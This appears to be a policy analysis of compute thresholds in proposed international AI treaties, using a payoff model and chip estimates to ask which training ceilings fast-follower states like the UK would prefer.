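# Sovereign AI programmes and the treaty thresholds fast-follower states would prefer

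## Treaty thresholds and the states that are trying to catch up

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation above which training an artificial intelligence (AI) model triggers legal duties. The European Union and South Korea have such thresholds in domestic law. Several researchers and campaign groups have proposed including one in a treaty under which states would license or ban the largest training runs worldwide. Their proposals mostly concern the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work. A worldwide rule would also bind states that are spending money to catch up with those two, including the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. These seven could want a high threshold to leave room for their own projects, or a low one to hold back the United States and China.

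### Training compute and why drafters use it

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well. This work is almost all arithmetic and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A run of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times the size of a run of 10^24.

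FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that peak the developer achieves, and the length of the run in seconds. Treaty drafters often use Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, as their reference. A cluster of 10,000 H100s working at half its peak would complete 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, 10^25 in a little over three weeks, 10^26 in just under eight months and 10^27 in more than six years.

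Drafters would rather set limits on what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this preference in their commentary to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the same team adds that a test after training might come too late to contain a dangerous model, and that inspectors can check a compute figure from outside by monitoring the chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues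 (2025), who want a mechanism for pausing large training runs, object in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that capability tests miss the dangers nobody has thought to look for.

Compute thresholds assume that training compute tracks capability, and it roughly does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) describes performance as corresponding to training compute, with occasional surprising leaps. But better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required falls about threefold each year, and MIRI suspects that the recent pace is a good deal faster. At a threefold annual rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match a run nine times as large today, so a fixed threshold would permit steadily more capable models.

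Another gap in a limit on training compute is that it does not count computation done after training. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were treating ever larger training runs as the path to more capable AI just as the major companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a finished model uses extra computation on each answer. Both gaps would let a state that is behind build more capable AI without exceeding the limit, and they would do the same for the United States and China.

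### Licensing thresholds and training ceilings

A treaty threshold is the amount of training compute at which a treaty's duties begin. It can be a licensing threshold, above which a training run needs prior approval, or a training ceiling, above which the treaty forbids the run. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a licensing threshold of 10^22 FLOP and a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

To get approval for a run between those two figures, the host state would have to report it in advance to an international technical body and give that body's staff access to the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or ask for changes. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause midway if the model showed worrying abilities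 or behaviour. Runs above 10^24 FLOP could not ordinarily be approved. The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, but a national general-purpose language model is not among the examples.

A national project may therefore survive a low licensing threshold if it gets the licences it needs, but it cannot survive a low ceiling. The value of a licence depends on who issues it, and under this draft either the United States or China, the two countries the seven are trying to catch, could block their projects. The French or Indian government might well prefer a modest ceiling with no licensing below it to a higher ceiling with licences that the United States and China control.

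The thresholds can also change after signature, so a state that signed either scheme would be accepting a revision procedure as well as the initial numbers. Under the same draft, the head of the technical body may change the thresholds immediately for thirty days if delay would pose a security risk. A longer change needs the consent of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the thresholds regularly and adjust them whenever developers reach a given level of performance with less compute than before. Because efficiency keeps improving, the thresholds would tend to fall under such a rule.

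### The thresholds in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and lists numerical thresholds for four of them. The four are the Scher draft, the Al Ramiah paper, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay that argues against building AI systems able to replace people in every area. The table sets the figures from *How to Catch a GPU* beside the terms of the proposals.

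| Proposal | Training ceiling (FLOP) | Lower tier (FLOP) | Terms of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Both figures appear in the draft treaty; the lower tier requires prior approval |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | The figure is an example of what regulators propose; the paper sets no ceiling |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence in the lower tier, according to Koopmanschap and Barten |
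| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | A hard cap at the upper figure and a duty to report above the lower one; Koopmanschap and Barten class the lower tier as licensing |

Two entries in the original comparison need correcting. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the lower tier of the Scher draft as a monitoring regime, but Article IV of that draft requires written approval in advance, so 10^22 is a licensing threshold. They also attribute a ban at 10^25 to Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper mentions that number once, as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and that brings "higher scrutiny" when a developer crosses it. The paper leaves the actual limit to a future governing body. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the entry may reflect what the group had in mind, but the earlier paper does not state a ceiling. Without that entry, the published ceilings are 10^24 and 10^27, a thousandfold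 gap with none in between.

Scher and colleagues chose the low end because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous system would take. They mainly fear superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they think could escape human control and cause human extinction. They therefore want a threshold below the level at which they expect danger with present algorithms, with some margin for algorithms to improve. MIRI assumed that a treaty would take one or two years to come into effect, by which time a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than it did in 2025. The figure was already slightly below the compute used to train good models of that year. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3×10^24 FLOP for its V3 model. The team calls its thresholds a best guess and admits that adopting them would be a gamble.

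This reasoning does not consider which states could reach the threshold. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, which any of the seven governments could afford many times over, so a ceiling at that level would constrain all of them from the first day. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would be much harder to reach, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its peak throughput would need almost eight months to get there.

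A treaty's effect depends on how it counts compute as well as where it sets the threshold. In the online edition of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines training compute to include data preparation, fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) and any other computation in the model's causal history. If one AI model's output was used to make another, the count includes the earlier model's compute, back to the most recent point where a human made a significant change. Under that definition, the total for a national model adapted from a foreign one would include the foreign model's compute. Scher and colleagues propose a separate rule for models that existed before the treaty, which developers could keep adapting, whatever the models' size, as long as the new training stays within 10^23 FLOP. A state that builds its national model from another developer's weights could care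 more about this rule than about the treaty's main compute limit.

Some of the proposals would also limit hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on processing speed of 10^19 FLOP/s in Miotti and colleagues' proposal and 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's, the peak speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Aguirre wants the caps to cover running AI as well as training it. The Scher draft has no such cap, but it would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, to be kept at a declared site open to inspection. Such clauses would apply even to data centres that never train a large model.

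Inspection becomes more intrusive as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually identify an unconcealed facility of about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but that detection gets much harder below that size. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. More actors could also break a low limit, so more would need watching. A low threshold would therefore both limit the seven states' training runs and give foreign inspectors a reason to visit sites they would not need to visit under a higher one.

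### Fast followers, middle powers and sovereign AI

In business, a "fast follower" is a firm that lets a rival open a market and then quickly enters it. A fast-follower state trails the United States and China in AI and spends public money, or steers private money, to narrow the gap. The seven are grouped together because they fit this description, but they differ in most other respects. India has a vast domestic market, and the two Gulf states have capital and energy. Japan is a major supplier of chipmaking equipment and materials. South Korea is home to SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the only three firms in the world that make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips.

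These assets could give the seven influence over a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that their Executive Council may expand to include states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, and South Korea might qualify because of its memory makers. They also concede that permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United Kingdom and France, will join only if the treaty suits their security and economic interests. They expect pressure from Washington and Beijing to be enough for most other countries, with economic sanctions available if it isn't. That may underrate the seven, but it means the most detailed draft treaty starts from what Washington and Beijing would accept.

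Much of the writing on this subject is about middle powers, a wider group of states that have influence in AI markets or diplomacy but no leading developer. All seven fast followers belong to it. A middle power that chooses to buy all its AI abroad would lose little at home under a training ceiling, but a fast follower has projects that a ceiling could stop. Arguments that middle powers should favour strict limits therefore may not apply to South Korea or the United Arab Emirates.

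Governments describe their spending as a pursuit of "sovereign AI", which can refer to three aims. One is to own chips, so that ministries and companies can run AI on national soil whatever happens abroad. A training ceiling hardly affects that aim, though inspections and caps on speed do. Owned chips are distinct from hosted compute, meaning data centres on a state's territory that foreign companies own or mainly use. Hosted compute adds to a country's total without giving its government a say over what runs there. The government could still be responsible for keeping those companies within the thresholds, because the Scher draft requires each party to stop any entity within its jurisdiction from exceeding them.

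Another aim is to own models, which means training them at home or at least controlling their weights. A ceiling directly constrains states with this aim, and a licensing threshold constrains them if the licensing authority is slow or hostile.

The remaining aim is secure access to foreign models, through a contract or alliance that the supplier would find hard to break. A ceiling would limit how good those models could become, but it need not cut off access. Under the Scher draft, for example, people could keep using existing models. A state that wanted only secure access might accept a low ceiling without much regret, and might even welcome one if it feared what American and Chinese companies would build next. Strictly, guaranteed access is a substitute for sovereign AI, which is a policy of holding AI compute, models or both under national control.

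No government is negotiating a treaty of this kind, and Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will for theirs is missing. There are no draft positions or votes to compare, so an observer has to infer the threshold each of the seven states would seek from what they do for other reasons: the computers they buy, the models they fund, the laws they pass, the statements they sign and the positions they took in earlier treaty talks.

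Chip purchases and reporting laws are weak evidence of the treaty threshold a state would prefer. A government that has bought 10,000 chips evidently wants computing capacity, but it may also want a ban on every training run too large for those chips. A law that makes developers file reports above a certain amount of compute shows what the legislature considers large, but it is little guide to the size at which the same state would accept a ban.

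## Theory: what a follower gains and loses as the threshold moves

Reading a government's purchases and laws as evidence of the threshold it prefers requires knowing what it would gain or lose at each possible threshold. A state's national reach is the largest training run its own developers could complete in a few months on compute they control. The leading American and Chinese developers have a much greater reach than a follower state does, and a training ceiling can lie below both, between them or above both.

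### Three places to put a ceiling

Let F stand for the follower's national reach, L for the leaders' reach and T for the ceiling. If T is below F, the ceiling binds everyone at the same size of run. If T is above L, it binds nobody until somebody's reach grows past it. If T is between F and L, it binds only the leaders. The follower can still carry out every run it could before, while the United States and China have to give up their largest.

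Most published thresholds would bind a state with a national reach of 10^26 FLOP as well as the leaders. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposals that would begin oversight at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, and one, by Tolga Bilge, that would also ban runs above 2.5×10^25. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty keeps the ceiling at 10^24. The 10^27 ceiling favoured by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would bind only the leaders, at least if the state trains its models from scratch.

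### A worked illustration

A small model shows which of these ceilings a follower would want. It measures everything in powers of ten, so a follower's reach of F = 26 means 10^26 FLOP. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a jurisdiction as having no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, nobody based there had trained a model at the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 by 30 July 2026. F = 26 therefore puts the follower at the upper edge of that group. The leaders' reach is assumed to be L = 27.5, about thirty times the follower's.

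The follower's capability, f, is whichever is smaller of F and T. The leaders' capability, l, is whichever is smaller of L and T. In symbols, f = min(F, T) and l = min(L, T). The follower's payoff is then:

payoff = f + m·l − b·(l − f) − r·l

The weight m is the benefit the follower draws from the leaders' AI, whether it imports the models or hosts the data centres. The weight b is what the follower loses by being behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes the most severe form of this loss, warning that Europe, Japan and others are at high risk of falling irretrievably behind. The weight r is the risk that the most powerful systems pose to the follower, whoever builds them. Nobody has measured any of these weights, and the values used here are invented.

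Collecting the terms gives (1 + b)·f + (m − b − r)·l. While T is below F, raising it by one power of ten raises f and l together and changes the payoff by 1 + m − r. Between F and L only the leaders' capability rises, and the change is m − b − r. Above L nothing changes. Three preferences follow:

- If r is greater than 1 + m, the state wants the ceiling as low as possible.
- If m is greater than b + r, it wants no ceiling.
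- Otherwise it wants the ceiling exactly at its own national reach.

A rival builder is a state that makes little use of foreign AI and minds being behind. With m = 0, b = 0.5 and r = 0.5, its payoff rises by 0.5 for each power of ten the ceiling rises up to F, and falls by 1 for each power of ten above F. With the ceiling at F, its payoff is 26 − 0.5×26 = 13. With no ceiling, it is 26 − 0.5×1.5 − 0.5×27.5 = 11.5. Even a ceiling of 10^24, with a payoff of 24 − 0.5×24 = 12, is better for this state than no treaty, because the leaders would lose three and a half powers of ten and the state only two. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht similarly warns that middle powers that misjudge AI progress may acquire an incentive to hinder it worldwide.

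An importer or host gets most of its AI from the leaders. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, makes the case for sovereign AI in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), but it also describes how the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and investment in infrastructure. With m = 1.2, b = 0.3 and r = 0.5, an importer or host gains 1.7 for each power of ten the ceiling rises up to F, and another 0.4 for each one between F and L. Its payoff is 26 + 1.2×26 − 0.5×26 = 44.2 with the ceiling at F, and 26 + 1.2×27.5 − 0.3×1.5 − 0.5×27.5 = 44.8 with no ceiling.

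A risk-averse state fears the most powerful systems more than it values AI of its own. With m = 0.2, b = 0.5 and r = 1.5, its payoff falls by 0.3 for each power of ten the ceiling rises up to F, and by 1.8 for each one beyond. Its payoff is 24 + 0.2×24 − 1.5×24 = −7.2 with a ceiling of 10^24, 26 + 0.2×26 − 1.5×26 = −7.8 with a ceiling at F, and 26 + 0.2×27.5 − 0.5×1.5 − 1.5×27.5 = −10.5 with no ceiling.

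| Ceiling (FLOP) | Rival builder | Importer or host | Risk-averse state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 12.0 | 40.8 | −7.2 |
| 10^25 | 12.5 | 42.5 | −7.5 |
| 10^26 (F) | 13.0 | 44.2 | −7.8 |
| 10^27 | 12.0 | 44.6 | −9.6 |
| None | 11.5 | 44.8 | −10.5 |

Only differences within a column are meaningful, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The risk-averse state gets most of its benefit, 2.7 of a possible 3.3, from bringing the leaders down to F. It would therefore vote with the rival builder for a ceiling of 10^26, and the two would disagree only about a lower one. The importer loses 0.6 if the ceiling falls from L to F and a further 3.4 if it falls to 10^24, so it has much more reason to oppose a ceiling of 10^24 than one at F.

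Because the model uses constant weights, a state's favourite ceiling never falls strictly between F and L. If the importer thought systems above 10^27 FLOP were far more dangerous than smaller ones, so that r rose from 0.5 to 1.5 at that point, each further power of ten would leave it 0.6 worse off. It would then want the ceiling at 10^27.

### How leaders and laggards differ over a pause

Game theorists have mostly studied a simpler choice, between pausing and racing. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence. In the model, a state that races is more likely to win, but winning that way carries a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both states. The paper derives how harmful a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of winning safely, before each state would rather pause.

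The frontrunner and the laggard have different thresholds for pausing. Suppose, as in one of the paper's cases, that the winner gains everything and there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and that the frontrunner has a 73 percent chance of winning if both sides behave alike. Under the paper's formulas, if the laggard pauses, the frontrunner does too, however mild a catastrophe would be. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard joins it only when a catastrophe would be at least 1.57 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. For two evenly matched states, this threshold is 0.76 for both. A laggard that pauses will probably lose anyway, so it gives up a good deal by not racing. Roussel and colleagues use the term "Subversion" for the outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing.

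A ceiling between F and L would make much the same situation lawful, because the leaders would have to stop while the follower could keep building until it reached the ceiling. But the laggard in this game has a real chance of winning, which few people would claim for the seven. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says that middle powers have little chance of winning the race and little power to halt it. It says that some may instead make a "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower in the hope that it will win and respect their sovereignty. In the payoff model, such a state would count as an importer. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make a stable pause harder to reach.

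### When national reach grows

As a state buys chips, F rises, and so does the ceiling that a rival builder wants. Suppose the state's reach triples each year, from 10^26 at signature to about 3×10^26, 9×10^26 and 2.7×10^27 on the next three anniversaries, and the leaders' reach without a treaty stays at or above 10^27.5. If the ceiling has to stay fixed and the state weighs all four dates equally, its best choice is 3×10^26. Raising the ceiling to that level harms the state at signature, when only the leaders can use the extra room, but benefits it on all three later dates. Going higher would harm it on two dates and help it on two, and the harm per power of ten is twice the help. A growing follower should therefore ask for a higher ceiling than it can use today. It could also ask for scheduled increases or a late start, as some second-rank states did in earlier treaties.

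Most writers on AI treaties say little about how limits would be loosened. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a cap on training compute might be raised in steps once certain conditions hold, such as expert agreement that development has become safe. The paper recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A follower whose reach tripled every year would have 243 times its original reach by the end of the first term. It would therefore care a great deal about who wrote the conditions and whether they accounted for its growth.

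The same growth could break up the treaty. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, which would include the United Kingdom and France but none of the other five, and that some less capable states may stay outside. Members could withdraw at four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to train at the limit and starting to build the data centre. India or Saudi Arabia could therefore cause the treaty's collapse just by catching up with its ceiling. Scher and colleagues share this worry, and estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt on others, the next closest developer would probably overtake them in a couple of years.

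Leaders would also worry about followers inside the treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both sides keep adding chips. A follower six months behind that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it began cheating a year into the pause, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to detect cheating and respond as the pause goes on, and in the paper's main example cooperation stops being worthwhile for both sides after about 19 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up from the same distance in 4.4 months even at the start. These figures rest on assumed values, but they suggest that leaders would want to limit chips as well as training runs. A cap on chips would stop F from rising, and a growing follower might mind that more than the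 ceiling.

### Better algorithms and borrowed knowledge

Better algorithms allow more capable models under any fixed ceiling, so a risk-averse state would want the ceiling to fall over time. A rival builder would want it to rise as its stock of chips grew, and the two would soon disagree over every revision.

In the model, a follower and a leader training at the same ceiling are equally capable. In practice the leader may have better algorithms and data, which would keep it ahead. A follower short of chips could try to compensate through research, but Scher and colleagues also propose restricting AI algorithms research that advances towards superintelligence. That restriction could matter more than the ceiling to a state with good researchers and few chips.

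Followers also learn from leaders, so a ceiling on the leaders may slow the followers too. To add this to the model, let a fraction d of whatever the leaders achieve beyond F pass to the follower. Each power of ten between F and L is then worth 1.5d − 1 to the rival builder, instead of −1. This value is positive when d exceeds two-thirds, so the rival builder, which had most wanted to hold the leaders back, would then oppose any ceiling.

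Gan's calibration suggests that d could be about that large. In it, knowledge spreading from the leader supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. A simpler version of the calculation gives a range from 58 percent, if the leader is eight months ahead, to 94 percent, if it is four months ahead. These percentages are only a rough guide to d, because the paper derives them from assumed catch-up times and its follower is probably closer to the leader than any of the seven is.

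### Licences a rival can refuse

The model can also show how much a rival builder loses if it is refused a licence. Miotti and colleagues propose requiring licences from 10^25 FLOP, with a ceiling of 10^27. This example assumes that the leaders always get licences and train at 10^27. A rival builder with a licence trains at 10^26, for a payoff of 26 − 0.5×1 − 0.5×27 = 12. Without one, it has to stop at 10^25, and its payoff falls to 25 − 0.5×2 − 0.5×27 = 10.5. Its payoff with no treaty is 11.5, so the scheme is worth joining only if its chance of a licence is better than two in three. A plain ceiling of 10^25 for everyone would give it 12.5, more than the licensing scheme would even if approval were certain.

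Governments have reasons to expect refusals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that proposals to govern compute meet resistance from countries worried about American dominance and "AI protectionism". It also points out that controls built into chips, such as location-based locks or remote off-switches, would concentrate power in the few states that produce chips, above all the United States. A follower subject to such controls could lose access to its own hardware as well as its licence.

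Scholefield and colleagues describe two proposals that would reserve the largest training runs for an international laboratory, with thresholds at 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. A state with a guaranteed share in the laboratory's models would have less to fear from a low threshold for its own developers, particularly if it already imported AI.

### Leaders who cheat or stay out

The payoffs so far assume that everyone obeys the ceiling. Suppose the follower obeys a ceiling of 10^24 while the leaders secretly train at L. The rival builder's payoff then falls from 12 to 24 − 0.5×3.5 − 0.5×27.5 = 8.5, below the 11.5 it would get with no treaty. It should refuse that ceiling if it puts the chance of cheating above one in seven. A ceiling at F avoids this risk, because the follower gives up nothing by complying and, if the leaders cheat, ends up where it would have been without a treaty.

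Distrust also changes what a risk-averse state wants. If the leaders obey, it prefers a ceiling of 10^24 to one of 10^26 by 0.6. If they cheat, the lower ceiling leaves it 3 worse off, because it falls further behind and no one is safer. Once it puts the chance of cheating above one in six, it prefers the higher ceiling, which is at its own reach. A government that is very afraid of advanced AI can therefore still reject a low ceiling if it has little trust in the inspectors.

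Inspections good enough for Washington and Beijing might not satisfy follower states. In Gan's main example, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because the cheat also has something to lose. A side that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The two leaders might accept those odds because each could resume its own programme if it discovered a breach, but a follower far behind has no comparable threat.

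The leaders may also refuse to join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might still sign, given plausible views of the prize and the danger. If not, the laggard could offer concessions. The leaders have particular cause to object to the rival builder's ideal ceiling, because they would give up one and a half orders of magnitude while the follower would give up nothing.

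A bargain could also run the other way, with a laggard giving up one kind of technology and the leader sharing other discoveries in return, as in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). When being first is worth a great deal, this bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A state too far behind poses no threat that would give the leader a reason to bargain, so a larger F would improve a follower's bargaining position as well as raise the ceiling it wants. Sharing would also raise m, and the rival builder would start to oppose any ceiling on the leaders if its m rose above 1.

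### Governments with more than one view

Different parts of a government weight m, b and r differently. A ministry courting foreign data centres will give m a high weight, a defence ministry may care most about b, and officials who test AI for dangerous abilities will tend to emphasise r. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this when they list "nested games" within states, such as the effort to stay in office at the next election, among the things their model leaves out. A government that gave equal weight to the rival builder's and the importer's views would still want the ceiling at F. If the importer's share of the weight rose above about 71 percent, it would want no ceiling at all, so a reshuffle or a large investment deal could reverse the government's position.

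Some states may also prefer to keep their position vague. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable middle powers can mediate between the great powers and certify claims that those powers cannot check for themselves. A state hoping for that role has little to gain from naming a threshold that either side would dislike.

### Predictions

Chip purchases will not show a state's type, because as long as no treaty exists and the leaders stay ahead, every follower gains 1 + b from each tenfold increase in national reach, even a risk-averse one that would gladly sign a low ceiling. Hardware and completed training runs can show where F lies and how fast it is rising, and therefore which published ceilings would affect the state.

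The way a state obtains its AI is better evidence of m. An importer or host should have much more hosted compute than compute of its own, and it should sign access agreements and avoid endorsing any limit on its suppliers. A rival builder should pay to train its own models even when better foreign ones are available. Its domestic laws should apply their heaviest duties only to training runs larger than its developers can manage, and it should try to raise those thresholds as its developers grow.

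A state's support for restraining the United States and China does not show whether it is a rival builder or risk-averse, since both types want the leaders brought down to F. When a rule would restrict its own developers, a risk-averse government should accept it if it trusts the inspections, while a rival builder should ask for an exemption, a later date or a higher threshold. If the model is right about rival builders, second-rank states in earlier arms and environmental treaties should have bargained for limits close to what they expected to have, rather than what they had when they signed.

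## Hardware: what training runs national compute could support

A state's national reach is the training compute its developers could get from the chips they control (chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × time). The estimates below assume a 100-day run at 40 percent of peak speed. A state's reach today includes only machines that already work, and it includes hosted compute only where national developers have a right to use it.

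### From chips to training runs

Isambard-AI is the United Kingdom's largest public AI machine. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, it has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which belong to the same generation as the H100 and have a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s each. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole machine would perform about 2.2×10^18 operations per second. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five days, 10^25 in 53 days, 1.9×10^25 in 100 days and 10^26 in about 530 days.

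The university advertises a speed of 21 exaflops (21×10^18 FLOP/s), about four times the peak used in this calculation. Lockwood's *Isambard AI* identifies this as an 8-bit figure. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and take a chip about twice as long to process. Nvidia's highest 8-bit ratings are doubled again because they apply only when the chip can skip half the calculations, which training seldom allows. Using the advertised figure in the formula would raise the estimated training run for the United Kingdom from 2×10^25 to 7×10^25 FLOP.

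Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 chips are about two and a half times as fast as the H100. Cluster figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, imply 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s per chip at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 100,000 such chips at 40 percent utilisation would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days.

Governments and companies often announce megawatts or money instead of chips, so it helps to convert between them. A data centre planned for Loughton, in Essex, was to run 23,040 GB300s on 50 megawatts, or about 460 chips per megawatt, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $2.7 billion, or $54 million per megawatt. The French developer Mistral is paying about the same per megawatt in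 Sweden, where Dagens PS's *Rekord* reports that it is investing €1.2 billion for 23 megawatts. The table uses the Loughton ratios to show what a state would need for a 100-day run at each of the main proposed thresholds. Its power and cost figures are for the newer chips.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100-class chips | GB200 or GB300 chips | Power | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 120 | 0.25 MW | $14 million |
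| 10^25 | 2,900 | 1,200 | 2.5 MW | $140 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 12,000 | 25 MW | $1.4 billion |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 116,000 | 250 MW | $14 billion |

Renting chips for a single training run costs far less than building a site to house them. MIRI put the rental cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at about a million dollars.

The same ratios help test whether announced budgets match announced capacity. Epoch AI's list includes a 1.5-gigawatt campus that DataVolt plans at Neom, in Saudi Arabia, under a $5 billion agreement. At about $3 million per megawatt, a sixteenth of the cost at Loughton, the money cannot cover more than a small part of the chips. A 3-gigawatt project in South Korea has a stated cost of up to $35 billion, or about $12 million per megawatt, which is also too little to cover more than a small part of the chips.

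The chips also have to exchange results after every training step, so slow connections leave much of the hardware idle. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) therefore counts chips as one cluster only if they are on a continuous campus. Developers can split a run between distant sites, but this requires fast links and usually reduces efficiency somewhat. For a large run, 30,000 chips scattered among a dozen providers are much less useful than 30,000 in one hall, though they may serve small projects just as well.

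All these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Training for 200 days would double the compute used in a run, and training mostly in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double it again. An inexperienced team might manage only 20 percent utilisation, which would halve the total.

### The United Kingdom

The British government paid for Isambard-AI and decides who may use it. The machine is a single connected cluster and the main part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that researchers, companies and public bodies can use for free. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects on AIRR's first two machines. To train one model of 10^25 FLOP, the government would have to turn away nearly all of Isambard-AI's users for almost two months. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500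 world ranking between November 2025 and November 2026.

Some of Isambard-AI's capacity goes to companies backed by the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, a state venture-capital fund that began work in April 2026. The fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company and offers up to a million hours of chip time. On GH200s at 40 percent utilisation, a million hours provides 1.4×10^24 FLOP. A single start-up could therefore narrowly exceed the training ceiling in the Scher draft with its full free allowance, but would need seven such allowances to reach 10^25 FLOP.

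Demand for those hours is well above supply. According to *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, a TechRadar opinion article by a strategist at the computing company io.net, start-ups asked the fund for more than 67 million hours in three months. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million hours a year if it runs continuously. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost exactly 67 million hours on these chips, so the government could use that many hours to support either one such run or the more than 200 applications.

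The other public machines add little to the largest possible run. Zenith, which opened at Cambridge in June 2026, cost £36 million, and its builders have not published its specifications, according to BeBeez (2026). At that price, it can probably support only training runs below 10^25 FLOP. The government has set aside up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that workers had only just completed the building's frame in September, and describes a machine for scientific modelling, such as simulating blood flow and predicting heatwaves.

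A separate £750 million will pay for the next AIRR machine, for which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was still looking for a site in the summer of 2026. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) sets out a first phase of up to 10 megawatts in early 2028 and a total of 20 to 30 megawatts by the financial year 2029/30. Thirty megawatts of GB300s would support a run of about 1.2×10^26 FLOP. But DSIT plans to spend £400 million of the budget on specialised hardware, largely for inference (running finished models). The remaining £350 million has to cover the general-purpose chips, the building and its power supply. At Loughton's prices, that sum would buy about nine megawatts, enough for a run of 3.5×10^25 FLOP, although chips bought in 2028 should provide more compute for the money.

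The government aims to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. Computer Weekly gives the target as 420 exaflops, twenty times Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops, presumably using the same 8-bit measure, which produces higher figures than the 16-bit one. In 16-bit terms the target would be about 105 exaflops. A 100-day run could reach 3.6×10^26 FLOP if all of that were in one place, but it will be spread over at least three sites. Even if the government meets its target in full, a training run on British public compute would fall well short of 10^27 FLOP at the end of the decade.

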